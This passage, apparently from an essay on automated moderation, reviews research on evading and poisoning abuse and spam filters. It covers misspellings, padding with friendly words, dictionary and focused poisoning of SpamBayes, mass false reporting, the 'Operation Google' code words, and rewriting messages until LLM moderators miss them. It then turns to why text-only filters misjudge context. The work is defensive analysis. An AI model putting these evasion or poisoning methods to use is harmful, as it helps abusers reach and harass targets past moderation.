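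To find good replacements, the team collected 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that classifiers recognised as offensive. The remaining 8.5 million probably included many that users or moderators had reported but software had missed, so they were a source of disguises that people had already invented.

Researchers tested the attack on five classifiers, using 240 offensive tweets. Half of the attacks lowered accuracy by at least 24 points, and the most damaging cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 69% to 23%. The simplest classifier, a list of offensive words, started with the lowest accuracy, 54%, but lost the least. With the replacements from deleted tweets, it still caught 38% on average, while the other four caught between 32% and 41%. The neural networks lost nearly all of their advantage over the word list under this attack.

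An attacker can keep rewriting a comment until it gets past the filter. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, used a program that revised messages after each failure and got past large language models acting as moderators about 80% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues had suggested temporarily blocking people after several failed attempts, which would slow this search but wouldn't stop an attacker who tests comments on a stand-in for the filter.

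### Whether the insult survives

For misspellings, the evidence is mostly against Jeong's expectation that disguising harassment would make it less effective. Kurita and colleagues had ten people rate the toxicity of 200 comments, half of them toxic, in either the original or the altered version. They found no statistically significant difference between the two versions.

Replacing words has a greater drawback for the writer, because it can change what the comment means. Rusert and colleagues showed crowdworkers 50 tweets that had been altered to get past a filter. The crowdworkers found 70% of them easy to read, against 74% of the originals, but only 62% kept their full meaning, and 34% kept part of it. A change in meaning matters less to a troll who wants a reaction from anyone than to someone who wants to hurt one person in a particular way.

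Old ways of disguising offensive expressions can still get them past the filter on a large site. In December 2024 and January 2025, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the Twitch tool that holds suspicious chat messages for approval. They used its strictest setting and sent the messages in private channels so that nobody else saw them. AutoMod caught all 50 offensive expressions in plain spelling. It caught 42% when they changed the spelling but kept the sound, and between 0% and 22% for five other kinds of alteration.

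The exceptions were a few very common slurs, including the n-word, which AutoMod caught in every disguise except reversed spelling. Covering the variants of a handful of words is manageable, and it would suit protocoach's short list of unmistakable insults much better than a filter with a vocabulary of thousands.

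## Whether retraining keeps the filter ahead

The usual remedy for a beaten filter is to retrain it on the messages that got past it. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered this way from attacks that used a fixed list of good words. On a live site, though, hostile writers can change their wording as soon as the filter catches up, and they can also interfere with the examples it learns from.

### The filter and the spammer take turns

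*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between two players. The owner trains a naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail. The spammer then looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get each message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth to him. The owner then adjusts the filter to account for those changes.

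In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam delivered and loses one point for each word he adds. He adds the words that most lower the message's spam score first, until the message passes the filter. If that would take more than 20 words, he sends the message unchanged. On the invented gaming site, adding the single word "thanks" is enough to get "you idiot" past the filter.

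The adjusted filter works out which messages the spammer would have changed into the one it received. If words occur independently, about 60 of the gaming site's 1,000 abusive comments contain both "you" and "idiot", and fewer than one of those also contains "thanks". Two or three of the 19,000 acceptable comments contain all three words, so the ordinary filter gives "thanks, you idiot" a 0.21 probability of being abusive. But if everyone who would have written "you idiot" now adds "thanks", about 60 abusive comments contain all three words, and the probability rises to 0.96.

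Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spams that the list had received.

| What the spammer may do | Spam that ordinary naive Bayes missed, of 481 | Spam that the adjusted filter missed, of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 letters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

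Every padded spam got past the ordinary filter, and the adjusted filter fully restored detection. It wrongly flagged only one legitimate message, in the synonym test. Synonyms were harder to counter, probably because they remove the suspicious words instead of outweighing them as padding does.

The false positives disappeared partly because the adjusted filter treats undisguised spam as legitimate, on the assumption that no spammer would send it. That is reasonable for spammers, but many people who post abuse have lost their temper and aren't thinking about the filter, so the gaming site's adjusted filter would let through a plain "you idiot". The site would have to run the ordinary filter alongside it, which would bring back the ordinary filter's false positives.

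The results also depend on the assumptions that the spammer knows every weight in the filter, that the owner knows what each change costs the spammer, and that nobody has tampered with the original training messages. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such complete knowledge is unlikely, though they think each side could make a rough guess.

As the two sides kept playing, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. Once the spammer's favourite friendly words had filled a round of spam, retraining made them useless and he dropped them. The next round of spam didn't contain them, so the filter learned to treat them as friendly again, and he could go back to them. The adjusted filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, so retraining was well worth doing, but it never put the filter ahead for good. A filter that kept older examples would presumably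 lose what it had learned about old tricks more slowly.

### Keeping friendly words apart

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, wanted a filter that could resist padding without having been trained on it. Like the splitting method in the 2025 review, theirs judges each part of a message separately. The best version divides a message into words typical of spam, words typical of legitimate mail, and neutral words, which separates added friendly words from the spam words.

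One study sorted 36,674 e-mails by date into eleven batches and trained the filters on each batch before testing them on the next. It inserted up to 500 good words into half of the spam in each test, and set every filter's threshold so that 90% of what it flagged was spam. Naive Bayes's recall fell from 98.4% to 50.0%, which suggests that nearly all the padded messages got through. The three-group filter's recall fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%.

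Retraining on padded spam also helped the ordinary filters a great deal. With enough padding in the training messages, good words in a new message began to count against it. But Jorgensen and colleagues stress that this works only if the spammer keeps using the same good words.

Their own method also did worse when they gave the spammer a list of the friendliest words in the filter's training data. The three-group filter's recall dropped to 74% and its precision to 77%. That was far better than naive Bayes, which caught under 6% of the spam, but they considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. When they kept only the spam-like words, padding had no effect, but recall never rose above 76%, even on untouched mail. This gives some idea of how much recall a filter might lose by ignoring friendly words, as Fleshman and colleagues proposed.

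On the gaming site, the method would put "you idiot" and "thanks" into different groups and catch the insult. It would not handle "idiiot", because Jorgensen and colleagues left disguised words out of their study.

### Poisoning the examples

Retraining requires new labelled messages, and hostile users write some of them. These users can therefore attack the filter in a second way, called poisoning, by corrupting the examples or labels it learns from.

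Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter downloaded more than 700,000 times. It sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. They tried to make the filter keep legitimate mail out of the inbox, rather than let spam in, so that the user would give up on it.

In Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack, the attacker sends e-mails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The user correctly marks these as spam, and after training on them, SpamBayes treats all those words as signs of spam. When 101 such e-mails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The researchers thought most users would gain nothing from a filter in that state.

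The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Each e-mail held the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, and by the paper's count 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Comment sites usually limit the length of a post, so this version of the attack poses little threat to them. At 50 words per comment, an attacker would need about 180,000 comments to deliver as many words as the 101 e-mails.

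The focused attack is a more serious threat to it. The attacker wants to hide one particular e-mail, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, so he sends spam containing words he expects it to include, like the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack e-mails to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to hide 20 chosen messages. Guessing nearly all of a message's words kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time, and guessing only 30% of them changed the filter's classification of 60% of the messages.

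A name is much easier to guess than a whole e-mail. Suppose a group of players called Marigold appears in 19 of the gaming site's acceptable comments and in no abusive ones. Trolls who dislike the group then post 50 insults that mention it, and the moderators correctly label them all as abusive. Now 50 of the 69 comments containing the name are abusive, so the filter gives a comment with the name and no other evidence a 0.72 probability of being abusive, and it starts flagging comments like "Marigold are recruiting".

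Nobody has to plan this. The word "gay" acquired its high weight on Wikipedia's discussion pages in the same way.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences:

- **Rejecting harmful examples.** Before training on a message, the program trains a small filter with and without it and compares the mistakes. This caught every dictionary attack e-mail and rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. It didn't work against the focused attack, because that attack damages the treatment of a future message that isn't in the test.
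- **Moving the thresholds.** If an attack raises every message's score, the program can raise its thresholds to match. Under the dictionary attack, no legitimate mail went into the spam folder any more, but nearly all the spam moved to "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

The defence that worked best protects against an attack suited to e-mail, and it does not solve the problem of the trolls who hate Marigold.

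### Does anyone really do this?

Two years before that study, the programmer John Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) and was not very worried. He noticed that companies selling non-Bayesian filters said poisoning worked, while those with Bayesian filters to defend, including Graham, said it didn't. He used "poisoning" to mean both padding and attacks on the training data, and much of the evidence he reviewed concerned padding.

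In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Its precision dropped from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested that filters should ignore common words, whose weights an attacker can easily manipulate.

Graham-Cumming also invented an attack in which he sent a filter spams that each contained a single made-up word, to dilute the evidence attached to the real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

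That verdict is still fair for attacks that dilute the word counts to get spam through. It is too optimistic about attacks that aim to block legitimate messages, which Nelson and colleagues achieved with about a hundred e-mails. Neither study shows whether attackers use such methods outside a laboratory.

Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to throw off Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't report that any succeeded, and Gmail combines several classifiers with the sender's reputation, so a spammer who corrupted one part would still have to get past the rest.

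### False reports

Spammers want Gmail's filter to learn that spam is harmless, but trolls may find it more useful to teach a filter that a harmless person is abusive. Bursztein tells designers to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content". His examples include a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017.

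*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government, hoping to have them removed from Facebook. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*, Hanoi replied that the accounts Facebook had removed belonged to "anti-state" elements. A Reuters story in BusinessWorld adds that Facebook had already shut down a separate Vietnamese group, E47, that July for mobilising its members to report posts they disliked.

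In Bolivia, people linked to the government and its party also combined fake accounts with mass reporting to suppress opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). Meta now lists mass reporting as a separate category of threat that it investigates.

These campaigns targeted people's accounts, and none of the reports of them describes an attempt to retrain a filter. But on a site that used complaints as training labels, the same complaints would also retrain the filter. Trolls wouldn't have to write insults about Marigold. If they complained about the 19 existing comments that mention the group, and the site accepted the complaints, the filter would give the next comment that mentioned Marigold a probability of about 0.95 of being trolling.

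Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples any one user contributes, so that a small group can't supply much of the training data. He also recommends running a new filter beside the old one on the same messages to look for sudden differences, and keeping a fixed collection of known good and bad messages that every new filter has to sort correctly before it goes live. He advises against punishing anyone based directly on users' reports.

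Per-user limits stop a few busy accounts, but the Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so an organised group could stay under the limit by recruiting more people. Bursztein notes that such limits, when sites use them to slow down attackers, have created a market in fake accounts. A fixed test collection has the same weakness as Nelson and colleagues' first defence, because it reveals damage to Marigold only if it includes comments about Marigold.

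The most reliable safeguard is to have a moderator check each report before it becomes a label, as SpaceOrigin did. Papegnies and colleagues had only 779 confirmed abusive messages, so a site that wants clean labels will have to train its filter on few of them. Checking also doesn't stop the trolls who put the group's name in real insults, since those labels are correct.

A personal filter, of the kind Graham wanted, is safe from other people's false reports because only its owner supplies the labels, but it is still vulnerable to focused attacks. If a harasser keeps naming a user's sister in his insults, the user will correctly mark them as abuse, and her filter may start to hide messages about her sister.

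### Code words

On 22 September 2016, a few months before Google launched Perspective, someone on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board proposed Operation Google. It was a response to Google's announcement of machine-learning tools against trolls. Users would replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies, writing "google" for Black people and "skype" for Jews. A filter that learned to treat these words as slurs would also flag people talking about search engines and video calls.

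A code word like this both evades the filter and poisons its training data. Misspellings are easier to deal with because few people type "idiiot" innocently, so the filter can learn it with little harm to other users. "Google" is harder because its innocent use is far more common than the hostile one.

Suppose "google" appears in 190 of the gaming site's acceptable comments, and the moderators label 50 new comments that say "you google" as abusive. After retraining, the filter gives "you google" a probability of 0.35 and lets it through. It gives "you can google it" the same score because "can" and "it" are neutral, so retraining on these words cannot make the filter catch the insult and pass the advice. If the moderators label 150 "you google" comments instead, both scores rise to 0.63 and the filter flags both. It would also flag about 57 of the old acceptable comments, which contain both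 "you" and "google".

*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, found that "google" appeared there at over five times its normal rate on the day of the announcement, and that the burst had died down four days later. By the time a site had collected enough examples to retrain its filter, most of the campaign would be over, and the filter would go on flagging people who were only referring to the search engine.

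Operation Google was also much smaller than the press coverage implied. In a 1% sample of Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of 3 million tweets on its busiest day. This count misses tweets that used the code words in ordinary sentences without the hashtag. On the board, users kept using the code words, but they also used the ordinary slurs as often as before.

Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, tried to detect the code on Twitter. They collected tweets containing six of the code words and labelled 1,999 by hand, 1,048 of them hateful. The rest were innocent, such as one about a family member "that always skypes me for family dinner". They then trained a support vector machine to classify tweets by the words they contained.

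Since every tweet in the collection contained a code word, the classifier had to rely mostly on the other words in the tweet. Tweets that also contained "gas", "white", "#altright" or a name in triple brackets, which antisemites use to mark people as Jewish, were more likely to be hateful. The classifier caught 873 of the hateful tweets (83%) and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 that were not hateful (25%).

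Magu and colleagues kept labelling tweets until they had about as many hateful ones as non-hateful ones, but normally fewer than half of the tweets containing "skype" or "google" are hateful. If one in a hundred were, then one in 30 of the tweets flagged by a classifier with the same error rates would be hateful. They partly got around this by looking for accounts with at least four flagged tweets, which are better evidence than one.

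The innocent tweets also included one from somebody who told a racist that everyone knew what "googles" and "skypes" meant. A filter that learned the code would probably also catch people objecting to it.

### Banned tags and algospeak

People who aren't trying to insult anyone also change their wording to get around moderation. Instagram banned searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and *Thyghgapp*, a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, examined what the communities using them did next. The title is one of their altered spellings of "thigh gap".

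Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) found that posts under altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations. This is weak evidence about abuse, because the people using the tags wanted to find each other and Instagram was blocking exact words rather than using a filter that learned. The bans also didn't necessarily make anyone worse, since the people most attached to a subject may also be the most willing to learn a new spelling. But the study shows that a community can continue a conversation under new names when a site bans the old ones.

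Users now call such language "algospeak", meaning wording that people can follow but moderation software can't. A disguise good enough to fool the software may also confuse readers. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) simulates this trade-off with language models playing the users, who need one set of strategies to get past the rules and another to get their meaning across.

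Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured the trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and disguised one to five of the most telling words in seven different ways, producing 700 messages. They then had seven large language models classify each message as misinformation or not and try to recover the original words.

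Code words were the most effective disguise. For six of the seven models, replacing an average of 1.7 to 2.7 words got half of the statements through. By contrast, one of the models still caught over 80% of the statements after five altered spellings. But code words were also the hardest to understand. The same model could reconstruct the original only 40% of the time when a statement contained a single code word, while it could recover most words with altered spellings.

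These "readers" were language models, so the study doesn't measure how well people understand code words. The topic was misinformation, and the researchers invented the substitutions, so they were unfamiliar to everyone. Fillies and colleagues expect people who share a culture or a long conversation to understand much more heavily disguised messages. If so, a target can easily understand a code word that strangers and filters don't recognize.

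### What the spammer needs and what the troll needs

Retraining works against spammers largely because their business depends on mass mailing. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a spammer selling a $50 product could make $25,000 if only 0.001% of recipients responded. That would take 500 sales, and therefore 50 million messages. The messages have to make sense to strangers, and nearly all the spam that Graham examined contained a web address. Each mailing also gives the filter's owners thousands of new examples to learn from.

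In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer stops changing his message when further changes would make it useless for selling the product. Trolls have no product to sell, but they seem to get much of their reward from the target's reaction. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* reports that users of a 4chan board who raid another site post screenshots of that reaction.

Trolls who want an audience are in a weaker position because they have to publish their code for others to follow it. Operation Google announced its vocabulary on an open forum and newspapers reported it within two weeks, so any moderator could have learned it at about the same time as its users. Large campaigns also repeat themselves, which gives the filter more to learn from.

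A harasser with one target can use code words that nobody else needs to understand, such as a nickname from school, the name of a street or a joke about an old quarrel. If she marks the message as abuse, her filter has only one example to learn from, and she has already read it. Graham's filter ignored any word with a count below five, so under that rule a harasser could use each new code word four times before it began to count against him.

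## Why the same words can be abuse or not

A nickname from school can be a greeting from one person and an insult from another. On MetaFilter, aparrish made the general point that harassment lies in the intention behind the text. A stricter version of this argument shows that a filter will keep making some errors however much it learns.

### The errors that training can't remove

A filter that judges messages only by their text gives identical texts the same score. Some texts are abuse in one setting but not in another, so the filter must be wrong about them in at least one setting. More training examples can teach it how often such a text is abusive, but not whether it is abusive in a particular case.

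Suppose players on the invented gaming site post "nice shot, idiot" 100 times, 70 times as banter and 30 times as abuse. A filter that flags the phrase makes 70 mistakes, and a filter that lets it through makes 30. Flagging half of the comments at random would lead to about 50 mistakes, 35 of them wrongful flags and 15 of them missed insults. So any text-only filter makes at least 30 mistakes on this phrase. The same reasoning gives a minimum for a whole site:

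fewest possible errors = the sum, over all distinct texts, of the number of times the text is abuse or the number of times it isn't, whichever is smaller

If a phrase is an insult in 30 of 100 comments, a filter that correctly gives it a probability of 0.30 will still make mistakes, and moving the threshold only changes who suffers from them. If a wrongful flag is at least as bad as a missed insult, the filter should let the phrase through and miss the 30 insults. If a missed insult is three times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold drops to 0.25 and the filter flags the 70 friendly comments.

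The argument proves that a minimum exists but not how large it is. Long comments seldom recur word for word, and they often reveal their setting ("see you at practice tonight, idiot"), so the minimum matters most for short comments, which are common in chat. The minimum applies to any program that receives only the comment, including a large language model.

If a site changes its rules to forbid "idiot" no matter who says it to whom, the phrase breaks the rules all 100 times and the filter can be right every time, but the site loses 70 friendly exchanges.

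When the text alone doesn't separate banter from abuse, the filter needs other information. Suppose 100 comments use the same words. Players on the recipient's friends list send 60 of them, 58 as banter and 2 as abuse. Strangers send the other 40, 12 as banter and 28 as abuse. A filter that lets all the comments through makes 30 mistakes, while one that lets friends through and flags strangers makes 14. The second could still be a naive Bayes filter, with "the sender is a friend" as one more token.

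A personal filter automatically captures some of the context, because all its messages have the same recipient. A phrase that is abuse 30% of the time across the site might nearly always be banter for a player who mostly talks to friends.

### Misreading a message

A word-counting filter also makes mistakes because it ignores word order. It gives the same score to "I'm not saying you're an idiot, you're right" and "I'm not saying you're right, you're an idiot", which contain the same words. A reader can tell them apart without knowing who wrote them, and so could a program that considers word order.

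Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a test for mistakes of this kind. They interviewed 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and several complained that software flags people who quote hateful posts to criticise them. The team then wrote 3,728 short messages, grouped into 29 tests, and paired hateful messages with similar harmless ones. Five people checked each message, and the team dropped any that fewer than four labelled as intended, along with others made from the same templates. The team also left out anything that a reader would need the conversation to judge, so a mistake on HateCheck is a misreading of the text rather than a result of missing context.

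The team tested four programs in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were copies of BERT, one trained on the 2017 tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labelled and the other on a different set of about 100,000 tweets. The other two were Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table gives the percentage of messages each program classified correctly.

| Type of message | BERT, 2017 tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
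|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate containing a slur | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Slurs that members of a group use for themselves | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Harmless swearing | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Hate that the writer rejects, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Hate that the writer quotes in order to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| All hateful messages | 76% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
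| All harmless messages | 36% | 49% | 48% | 87% |

SiftNinja's good results on harmless messages mean little, because it let through 91% of the hateful ones. The other three programs could recognize harmless swearing, but they handled slurs and quotations much as a word list would. All three could take account of word order, but this was not enough to distinguish abusive uses of those words from harmless ones.

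Better training examples might fix these mistakes. The first BERT correctly judged 17 of 19 harmless uses of a variant of the n-word, while the second, the same network trained on different examples, got all 19 wrong. This fix may not carry over easily to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a ten-language version of HateCheck, leaves out reclaimed slurs (slurs that a group has adopted for itself) because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

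### Five kinds of context

Context can mean whatever the message answers, who is writing to whom and how they get on, what the sender has written before, what everybody else is sending the same person, or the community's norms and shared knowledge. A filter would have to look in a different place for each. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) stresses the community and argues that abuse has to be examined in its regional and historical setting.

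| Message | When it is harmless | When it is abuse | What a filter would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You idiot" | A friend says it after a bad move | A stranger says it out of nowhere | The people |
| A copied threat | The target posts it to report it | The sender posts it | The people and the conversation |
| A reclaimed slur | A member of the group greets another | An outsider uses it against them | The people and the community |
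| A picture of an egg carton | It accompanies a recipe | Trolls send it to a woman journalist | The people and the community |
| "That didn't actually happen" | It answers a rumour about a player | It answers a statement about the Holocaust | The conversation and the community |
| "Could you share your source?" | A reader asks once | The same person asks for the fortieth time | The history |
| "Disappointing article" | One reader writes it | Three thousand people write it in an hour | The crowd |

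The target of a threat often adds her own words when she reports it, and a program that interprets language well can use them to distinguish her report from the threat itself. If she pastes the threat without comment, her post is identical to the abuser's, so a filter that uses only the text must misclassify one of them.

The egg carton picture is a taunt about a woman's fertility. It contains no words for a word-counting filter to use, and an image-recognition program detects the eggs but not the taunt. As with code words, a filter that learned to block these pictures would also hide innocent ones, such as photographs of somebody's shopping.

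*Conversational Networks For Automatic Online Moderation* (Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues, 2019) gives the Holocaust example. The reply contains no insulting word. To recognise it as abuse, a reader needs to see the previous message and know that the Holocaust happened and why people deny it.

In persistent questioning and pile-ons, no single message is abusive, so the person labelling examples has nothing to label as abuse. If a moderator marks all three thousand copies of "Disappointing article" as abuse, the filter learns to hide ordinary criticism, and if she marks none, it learns nothing about the pile-on. A limit on how many messages one person can receive from strangers in an hour would deal with the pile-on better than any score based on the words in the messages.

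### How often context changes the judgment

The minimum depends on how often context changes people's judgment of a message. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Toxicity Detection* on 250 comments taken at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment, while another also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Each group gave three judgments per comment, and the majority judgment differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%.

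The effect looks small because most comments are harmless with or without context. The first group called 11 comments toxic and the second called 16 toxic, but they agreed on only 7 of the 20 comments that either group found toxic. A filter that copied the first group perfectly would miss 9 of the 16 comments that the second group, which had seen the context, found toxic. These numbers are very small, and some of the disagreement probably comes from having different people in the two groups.

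The team then tested whether context helps software detect toxic comments. It collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half from people who saw the context and half from people who didn't, and trained several neural networks with and without the previous comment. None improved consistently with it. When Perspective, which the team couldn't retrain, received the previous comment too, its chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose from 79% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

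This is only weak evidence that context is useless. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, and each test used a fifth of the comments, so a program could show improvement on only about 30 toxic ones. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context-sensitive comments were too rare in their data for the programs to learn from.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) tested that explanation with 10,000 random posts from an archive of online comments. Ten people had already rated each post on its own, and five more rated it after seeing the previous post. The majority label, toxic or not, stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. Perspective's average error across all the posts was about the same with or without the previous post. However, adding the previous post clearly reduced its error on posts whose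 ratings had moved by at least 20 percentage points. So the average over a random sample can hide a real benefit, because few of the posts benefit.

Context made raters more lenient in this study. The share who called a post toxic fell for 24% of the posts and rose for 10%. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until you know that the previous post asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Xenos and colleagues describe this result as consistent with the 2020 study, but in that study the number of comments rated toxic rose when raters saw the context. Those raters, who were judging Wikipedia comments, also had to say whether the previous comment was more or less toxic, which may have made them look for hostility.

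Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a much larger effect on Twitter. They took 8,018 tweets that each followed an earlier tweet in a thread, from a collection in which about a third of the tweets were abusive. Crowdworkers judged every tweet after reading the thread, and three months later workers from the same pool judged the tweets without it. Workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the thread but only 800 (10%) with it.

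Many of the tweets that changed were jokes between people who seemed to know each other. In one thread, a user says they are about to phone somebody who ignored an email, and asks for luck. The reply is "I'm f*cking hanging up now." On its own it looks like the end of a quarrel, but in the thread it is a friend pretending to be the person called.

A filter that agreed perfectly with the workers who saw only the tweet would flag 1,472 tweets, but people who had read the thread would consider at most 800 of them (54%) abusive. Their judgments also depended less on swearing. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the label "abusive" matched the presence of a word from a list of profanities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result was 0.77 for tweets on their own and 0.39 for tweets in their threads.

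Text-only filters look better than they are when they are tested on labels from people who saw only the tweet. BERT had an F-measure of 0.83 on abusive tweets when its training and test labels both came from people who hadn't seen the thread. When the labels came from people who had, and BERT also received the earlier tweets, its best result was 0.57. The gap remained when both versions had the same number of abusive and acceptable tweets, with scores of 0.84 and 0.61. Most of the collections used to test abuse filters have labels from people who saw single messages, so scores on them measure agreement with readers who, like the filter, hadn't seen the rest of the conversation.

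The study probably exaggerates the effect of context in two ways. Only 38% of the abusive tweets in the original collection were still online, against 55% of the others. Twitter or the writers had presumably removed much of the worst abuse, which people would recognise without a thread. Menini and colleagues also stress that longer threads made tweets look less abusive. Workers who read more than five earlier tweets called only 6% abusive, while those who read just one called 12% abusive. But tweets late in a thread looked milder even without context, when workers called 14% of them abusive, against 20% of tweets from the shortest threads. Context lowered the share by 56% in long threads and 42% in the shortest, so thread length did matter, but less than the 6% and 12% suggest.

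The results of the three studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Context changes the label of about one in twenty comments in a random sample, and considerably more in a sample with a lot of swearing. Among comments that look abusive to somebody, it may change the label of around half. The one-in-twenty figure describes the average comment, but a filter only acts on comments that look abusive. All three studies also used very little context, usually just one comment and at most the earlier part of a thread. None could detect that two users were friends if the thread didn't show it, that a question was the fortieth in a series, or that a comment was part of a group attack.

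### What the sender's record adds

Consumer Reports argues against blocking whole accounts on the grounds that only 2.9% of abusive accounts' comments are toxic. That figure comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022), which covers January 2020 to June 2021. Kumar and colleagues counted an account as abusive if Perspective had scored at least one of its comments above 90% for severe toxicity. These 929,000 accounts were 3.1% of all accounts but wrote a third of all comments. The paper gives the toxic share as 2.9%, but its totals of 14 million toxic comments out of 559 million give 2.5%. Both figures are rough, because Kumar and colleagues estimate that 28% of the comments they counted as toxic weren't, and their strict threshold missed many that were.

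An abusive record alone is therefore very weak evidence that any one comment is abusive, but it is useful in combination with the words. Kumar and colleagues checked samples of comments by hand. Among comments that Perspective scored above 80%, 72% were toxic if the account had an abusive record, and only 29% were if it didn't. The odds that such a high-scoring comment is toxic are about six times as high if the account has an abusive record. A naive Bayes filter could include the record as another token, with a weight about 1.8 higher for accounts that have one. Each percentage comes from only 200 comments, so the exact weight is uncertain.

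Perspective gave high scores to many sexually explicit comments in adult communities, where people often post pictures to get such replies. The team removed 79 million comments from these communities before counting abuse, because the scores didn't match what the communities considered acceptable.

Most abuse on Reddit was a single reply from a stranger. Of the 1.6 million accounts that received toxic replies, 7.2% had an abuser who came back repeatedly, often in several communities, and 3.3% had several abusers attacking at once. Persistent harassment and pile-ons are probably more common than this, since the study detected toxicity from the text alone and would have missed people who harass with polite questions and mobs that use mild language.

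Three-quarters of the targets had no earlier contact with any of their abusers, which seems to support making a filter stricter with strangers, as some of the proposals for Twitter suggested. But a stranger's message would be a stronger sign of abuse on a service where people mostly talk to friends than on Reddit, where nearly everybody is a stranger. About 89% of the links between an ordinary Reddit account and the people it replied to consisted of one reply, compared with 87% for abusive accounts.

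### A filter that ignores the words

On SpaceOrigin, the team that had built the word-based filter tried a much larger amount of context. It built a second filter that pays no attention to what players write, only to who talks and when. Papegnies and colleagues describe how it classifies a message:

1. It takes the 1,350 messages around the one in question, about half from before and half from after, and moves along them with a window of ten messages, about as many as the game's chat box shows.
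2. At each step, it assumes that the newest message in the window is a reply to the authors of the other nine, and especially to the most recent. It draws a link from the newest author to each of them or strengthens the link that is already there.
3. The result is a graph, a network in which each player is a point and each link shows how intensely two players are talking. The filter makes separate graphs for the messages before, the messages after, and the whole period.
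4. It calculates 459 measurements from the graphs, such as the number of players, the share of links that go both ways, and how central the author is. A support vector machine uses these to decide whether the message is abusive.

Papegnies and colleagues tested the graph filter on 1,890 acceptable messages and 655 of the 779 confirmed abusive ones, leaving out those whose surrounding conversation they couldn't recover. Its F-measure was 83.9%. They compare this with 76.5% for their word-based filter of 2017, which was tested on equal numbers of abusive and acceptable messages. With equal numbers, the graph filter scored 88.9%, so the published comparison understates its advantage.

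Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Abusive Language Detection in Online Conversations by Combining Content- and Graph-based Features* (2019). They tested a word-based filter, the graph filter and a combination of the two on the same 655 abusive and 655 acceptable messages. In the best combination, a third program made the final decision from the two filters' scores. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall. The final column applies the error rates to all four million messages in the game's database, as in the earlier estimate.

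| Filter | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | False alarms for each abusive message caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 78.6% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 23% | 1,400 |
| Graphs only | 90.2% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 10% | 560 |
| Both | 94.1% | 92.4% | 93.3% | 6% | 320 |

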